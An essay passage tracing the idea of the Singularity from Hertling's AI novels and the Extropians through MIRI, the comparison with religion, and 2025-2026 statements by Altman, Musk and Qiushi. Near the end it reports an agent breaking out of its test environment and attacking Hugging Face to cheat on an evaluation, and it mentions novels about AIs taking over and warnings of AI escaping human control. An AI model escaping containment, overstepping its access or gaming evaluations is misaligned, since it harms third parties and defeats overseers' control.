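It does not count heavily against the strong claim either, because Hertling had to write AIs that readers could follow. Adam can out-think the entire human race but still loses to a small group of people because the plot requires it. Real AIs might also have goals that nobody can state so briefly. Ryan wrote ELOPe's instruction himself, whereas today's AI systems acquire their goals in training.

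Hertling wanted people to plan for strong AI, and wrote that they should discuss it as they do water shortages and climate change. At one convention, most of the audience and the other speakers thought strong AI was fifty years away. He found this dangerous because people feel no need to think about anything so distant. Danaylov (2015), *William Hertling*, interviewed him again about the last novel, and they discussed an off switch for the internet and whether AI or humanity is the greater danger.

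### Readers and reviewers

People who work with computers have praised the novels most warmly. Walker thought *Avogadro Corp* captured life in a technology company exactly, and called the idea of an AI taking over purely through an email service "beyond clever". He wrote that Hertling gets so much of the technology right in the second book that even some of its more outlandish scenes seem plausible. Howitt, who reviewed the first novel for a hall of fame of cybersecurity books, did not recommend it for inclusion, but he praised the accuracy of its security details and called it a must-read for people interested in applications of AI.

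Some of the praise comes from people connected to Hertling. Feld published Hertling's article on prediction and appears as a minor character in *The Last Firewall*. Gene Kim, whose endorsement Hertling prints, founded Tripwire with him. Hertling says readers tend either to love the technology in the first two books or to find it utterly implausible.

Warwick gave *A.I. Apocalypse* four stars out of five for its ideas but thought the style and execution of both early novels were "much weaker". Warwick also complained that the second needed an editor and a proofreader. Hertling published the series himself. He spent eight months revising *The Last Firewall* for a literary agent before giving up on a traditional publisher. He then found that the first paperback copies were missing four paragraphs from one of the most exciting scenes.

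Warwick also wrote, incorrectly, that neither of the first two books had been a candidate for a literary award. *Avogadro Corp* won *Foreword Reviews*' prize for the best science fiction book of 2011. *A.I. Apocalypse* was nominated for the Libertarian Futurist Society's Prometheus Award, though Hertling acknowledges that it was not a finalist.

Feld recommends the novels to anyone who wants to understand the future, but after reading the last one alongside *I, Robot*, he concluded that even brilliant people have no idea where things are heading. He sees no conflict between these views because he thinks people can prepare for machines only by understanding many different scenarios. The books are also required reading on the US Air Force's Future Combat Strategy course, according to a University of Colorado note on Hertling.

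## The movement around the word and the comparison with religion

Enthusiasts organised around the idea of the Singularity long before Hertling wrote his novels, first in magazines and on mailing lists, and later in institutes with staff and donors. Almost from the beginning, critics have compared their beliefs to a religion, and several of the first critics to do so were members of the movement.

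### From a mailing list to two institutions

In 1988 Max More and a fellow student, Tom Bell, launched *Extropy*, a magazine for people who hoped technology would overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The Extropians email list followed in 1991. Its members discussed freezing the dead for later revival, copying minds into computers and creating digital money.

People in the movement did not agree on what the Singularity was. Yudkowsky recalls that an old Extropian FAQ defined it as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He objects that nothing follows from this definition, since it picks out a date without giving any reason to care about it.

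In 1998 Yudkowsky was eighteen and one of the idea's most fervent supporters. In his contribution to Hanson's debate, he warned readers that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". His T-shirts read "Singularity 2005", a date he called a target rather than a prediction. He thought superintelligent minds would be better than people at working out what is good. He argued that if they exterminated someone, their reasons would be so compelling that the victim, given the same intelligence, would agree.

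In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins, to help create such a mind sooner. Within a few years he had decided that a superintelligence would not have good values unless somebody worked out how to instill them, and the institute turned to that problem instead.

From 2006 the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Speakers at the first, held at Stanford University, included Kurzweil, Bostrom and sceptics such as the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. In 2008 Kurzweil and Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University on a NASA site in California. It mostly taught entrepreneurs and executives how to profit from rapidly improving technologies, and was not a university in the usual sense.

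Singularity University was now using the word for a business opportunity, while the Singularity Institute used it for an event that might kill everyone. At the end of 2012 the university bought the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

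### Why researchers chose other words

The first proposals to replace the word came much earlier. In 1998 Peter McCluskey, another of Hanson's commentators, complained that its mathematical sense encouraged people with apocalyptic leanings to imagine a sudden vertical jump when they should expect an S-curve. He suggested "the transcendence" instead. Vinge liked that term because it did not imply that anything became infinite, but he noticed that people sometimes associate transcendence with religious transformations.

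Yudkowsky eventually stopped using the word "Singularity". In 2016 he told the science journalist Horgan, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that it had become "a suitcase word", with too many incompatible meanings packed into it. Horgan's 2008 interview with Yudkowsky was an example of the confusion. Horgan had assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil, and the conversation went badly.

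The two men agree that superintelligence is important but disagree about nearly everything else. Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can use Moore's law to predict when AI will arrive. He also doubts that the first superhuman minds will come from merging people with machines. By analogy, he pointed out that a century after the first cars, engineers could barely begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse, and a car would still be faster. He thought the world had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is hard to reconcile with steady acceleration.

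Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for similar reasons. He complained that people had used it in many different senses, and that it had acquired an almost millenarian air, suggesting a coming age of perfection. His argument needed none of this.

The replacement terms are narrower. "Intelligence explosion" refers to a process, "superintelligence" to a kind of mind, and "AGI" to a level of ability. "AGI" spread in the 2000s, and researchers adopted it to distinguish general systems from the specialised programs that most of the field was building. Someone can believe in any one of these without the others, and none of them implies that the future is unknowable. Their meanings are not completely settled, and people still argue about whether AGI already exists.

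The change has lasted. The encyclopedia page on LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky started, lists three meanings of "Singularity" and notes that the site mostly uses the word to mean an intelligence explosion. *The Problem* (2024), which sets out MIRI's position, uses the term "smarter-than-human AI" and warns that building it this decade would lead to "an unprecedented catastrophe". *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two eminent AI researchers, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automating AI research could cause an intelligence explosion.

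### The comparison with religion

The comparison with religion continued after the vocabulary changed, because it concerns what people believe and why. The best-known version comes from the novelist Ken MacLeod, who called the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds" in 1998. Some Christians believe that God will take the faithful up to heaven in an event called the Rapture.

The Singularity movement resembles a religion in several ways. Believers expect a complete transformation of the world, probably within their lifetimes, and many also expect to escape death. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, co-wrote a health guide subtitled *Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. In the believers' account, a small group sees the event coming while everyone else carries on as usual, and what lies beyond it surpasses human understanding. Yudkowsky's 1998 essay contains all of these ideas.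 He called the last stage "the Techno-Rapture or Final Dawn" and wrote that it happens to every intelligent species unless it destroys itself first.

More, who had helped to start the Extropian movement, was uneasy about this. He wrote in 1998 that the idea combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes", and that its appeal was a reason to examine it critically. Damien Sullivan, another member of the list, told Yudkowsky that believing in minds whose thoughts people are inherently unable to understand looked to him like religious faith.

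The novelist and physicist David Brin placed the idea in a long history of people hoping to reach a higher state of being, usually through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline. He called the modern hope of getting there through knowledge and skill "techno-transcendentalism". Marxists and Freudians expected people to become happy once they applied Marxist or Freudian models of society or the mind. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human animal. In the 1950s enthusiasts for nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter, and in the 1970s others placed their hopes in space colonies. Brin noticed that members of such movements often feel contempt for the society around them, which tends to be unkind to "bright philosophers, or nerds".

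Brin's history suggests a stronger argument than the resemblance to religion alone. If every generation attaches the same hope to its newest technology, and no technology has fulfilled it yet, the latest one probably won't either.

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, made the most detailed academic case for the comparison with religion in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel alienated from the present world and expect a new one soon, where they will live in purified bodies. In the ancient texts God provides the new bodies, while in Moravec's and Kurzweil's books people copy their minds into machines. Geraci also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, and among users of the virtual world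 *Second Life*, some of whom hoped to move there permanently.

His evidence is good for the authors he read, a few enthusiasts writing for the public. It is much weaker for researchers who find an intelligence explosion plausible but do not want to live in a computer.

Sandberg's criticism bears most directly on prediction. In a passage that Broderick quoted in 1998, Sandberg separated three ideas of the Singularity: the inflexion point from the Extropians' definition, the wall or prediction horizon, and the Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable. He considered the Transcension the most dangerous of the three. He complained that many discussions of it closed with the remark that "we cannot predict anything about the post singularity world", which ended all inquiry just as believers do by saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought this view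 made people feel helpless, because they came to see the event as all-powerful and inevitable.

Hanson reported that many of Vinge's fans went further and rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the period after the Singularity. He begged Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge did not quite do that, but he answered that thinking about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death" if the transition was slow.

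### What a believer's motives can prove

Yudkowsky replies that critics who compare the Singularity to religion are attacking something nobody has argued for. When he divided the subject into three schools in 2007, he added a fourth meaning, which he called Apocalyptism. In his parody, someone who has read a blog post about a newspaper article concludes that crazy nerds expect "some kind of unspecified huge nerd thing" to happen, and dismisses it as "geek religion". He argued that this fourth meaning leaves out the reasons the three schools give for their claims.

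In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set out an argument for the Singularity in three steps. He argued that, unless something prevents it, people will build AI as capable as themselves, which will lead to AI more capable than any person, and then to AI far beyond human ability. A critic can reject any of these steps and say why. Describing the Singularity in religious terms doesn't help to decide whether, for example, each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find.

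But Yudkowsky's complaint is not entirely fair to the critics, because he had used religious language himself. Only nine years earlier, he had written about the Techno-Rapture and promised that it would happen whatever anyone did.

Replying to Brin, Vinge said he suspected that he had come to the subject hoping that logic and technology would lead to conclusions that suited "some kind of inner needs". He added that any thinker who denies having such a bias is "at least self-deceiving". Yudkowsky's essay resonated strongly with him, and he took this as a reason to be careful. The essay argued that the Singularity is both good and almost inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most successful ideologies had relied on the same two claims, whether or not they were true. He also said that the claims are sometimes true, and that the only remedy is to compare the scenarios with events as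 they unfold.

Brin's own conclusion relied partly on hope. After listing the failed dreams, he said he believed a singularity was highly likely because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He argued that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so quickly that only a rapid growth in wisdom could save everyone, but that danger is not a reason to expect such growth.

Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality, and he asked Yudkowsky why that was wrong. Yudkowsky answered that Horgan was "trying to forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapists whether or not machines can improve themselves, he argued, so meeting an escapist is weak evidence either way. He thought it better to look for facts that would differ if machine intelligence had a ceiling near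 the human level. With such a ceiling, for instance, progress in computer chess should have become much harder once programs passed the best human players, and it didn't.

This is right about the machines, but motives do matter in judging testimony. Suppose someone gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance. An impartial expert might believe in it 80% of the time if it is going to happen and 20% of the time if it isn't, so learning that this expert believes in it should raise the estimate to 50%. An expert who longs for immortality might believe in it 90% of the time in either case, so that expert's belief should leave the estimate at 20%. Discovering the motive therefore removes what the testimony added, but doesn't push the estimate below 20%.

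The same goes for the motives of people who sell AI, and for sceptics who would find superintelligence frightening or embarrassing to believe in.

If people predicted AI because they hoped it would save them, their dates should tend to fall shortly before their own expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala checked the forecasts they had collected and found no such pattern. This counts against the simplest version of the charge of wishful thinking, though it does not rule out subtler forms of hope.

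Brin's list has a weakness too, because it contains only failures. For most of history, parents could do little but pray that their children would survive, and nearly half of children died young. Some people in the eighteenth century believed that science would change this, and it did. History alone cannot settle whether the Singularity belongs with sanitation and vaccines or with eugenics and space colonies, because that depends on the evidence about machines.

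One reply to the comparison with religion is that Yudkowsky changed his mind because of an argument about values. He gave up the most comforting part of his belief, that a superintelligence would be good because it was wise, but still believed it would be powerful. This is a stronger reply than pointing out that MIRI and others began to predict disaster instead of paradise, since religious prophecies of the end usually include destruction.

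Of everything on the critics' list, the claim that nothing can be predicted beyond superintelligence is the hardest for believers to defend. There would be evidence of whether an intelligence explosion had happened, but "nobody can know", given as the answer to every question about the future, is very difficult to correct. Sandberg's comparison with the Will of God fairly applies to that answer.

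### Altman's gentle version

While researchers were abandoning the word, the leaders of AI companies picked it up again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opens his short June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He then says that so far it is much less weird than it seems it should be.

Altman never defines the Singularity, but he describes how it feels. He says people are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. "This is how the singularity goes," he writes, as wonders become routine. His explanation combines accelerating change with some of Good's loop. Scientists have already told him that AI has made them two or three times as productive, and he calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He expects robots to build more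 robots, and data centres eventually to build other data centres.

He thinks the change will be hard to imagine beforehand but manageable to live through. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", he writes, although it is one smooth curve. Any exponential looks this way. If something doubles every year, then on any date it will be about a thousand times larger in ten years and was about a thousand times smaller ten years ago. Every point looks like the start of the steep part, so nobody can tell from the curve alone that the takeoff has begun.

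The event horizon metaphor suits him better than he may have intended. According to general relativity, a traveller falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon, but could never come back.

Altman's Singularity does not include the strong unpredictability claim. He admits that it is hard even to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, yet he makes many forecasts. He expected systems that could produce novel insights in 2026, and he was right, as that year's mathematics shows. He thought robots might do useful tasks in the real world in 2027. He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes.

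Altman's critics objected more to his reassurance than to his dates. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz wrote that he thought Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. Altman does say that people must first solve the alignment problem, by which he means getting AI systems to act on what people really want over the long term, but he gives it only one paragraph. He also promises "intelligence too cheap to meter", which nearly repeats the promise about nuclear power on Brin's list.

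### Announcements of arrival

In July 2026 Altman dropped most of the qualifications. He said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, 2026). *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) reports that he also said he had been waiting for this his whole life.

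A few days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in order to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not the Singularity. The models were still pursuing a task that people had set, and OpenAI was able to shut them down. Jackson thought a real Singularity would also require AI that chose its own goals and could sustain itself. This is yet another meaning of the word, based more on independence than on intelligence, and neither Vinge nor Kurzweil included it in the definition.

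Elon Musk had been announcing the Singularity since January. In an interview with Diamandis, he said that people had already entered it and described it as "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", according to LaPresse (2026). Musk used the image to mean that nobody can go back, whereas Vinge's school uses it to mean that nobody can see what lies beyond. He then predicted an age of extraordinary abundance, so he was not claiming that the future is unknowable.

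His evidence has varied. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reported that in early February he described a new social network for AI agents as the beginning of the Singularity. In late July he wrote that "AI is already superhuman at many things". That is true, but being superhuman at some tasks does not meet Vinge's condition, since chess programs have been superhuman at chess for decades.

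Electrek (2026) compares Musk's declaration that "2026 is the year of the Singularity" with his earlier forecasts. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when that year ended he moved the date to 2026. This record is a reason to give his announcements little weight as evidence. He and Altman also run companies that gain if investors believe them.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus complained that chief executives say outlandish things for a living and that nobody knows what it means to say the Singularity has arrived. The second complaint is more serious, because the claim cannot be right or wrong until someone defines the Singularity. Under Good's definition, the question would be whether machines now design better machines without much human help. If the test is whether life has become unrecognisable, Altman's own essay counts against him, because he writes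 that people will still love their families and swim in lakes.

### The warning in Qiushi

The most surprising statement came from the Chinese Communist Party, whose theory journal, *Qiushi*, posted an essay on global AI governance on 16 November 2026. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

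The essay uses 智能爆发, the Chinese for Good's "intelligence explosion", rather than 奇点, "singularity". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence. It also reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. The idea of self-improving machines was already familiar in China, where the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

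Qing Yuan comes close to the mild unpredictability claim. The essay describes AI's prospects as highly uncertain and says that traditional evaluation methods can hardly foresee the limits of advanced agents. It compares governing AI to aiming at a moving target, with no mature experience to copy. From this it draws the opposite conclusion to the one that worried Sandberg, calling for monitoring, early warnings, emergency plans and red lines so that AI always stays under human control. It does not ask anyone to slow down. A shorter version, Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the warning eleven days later without the proposals.
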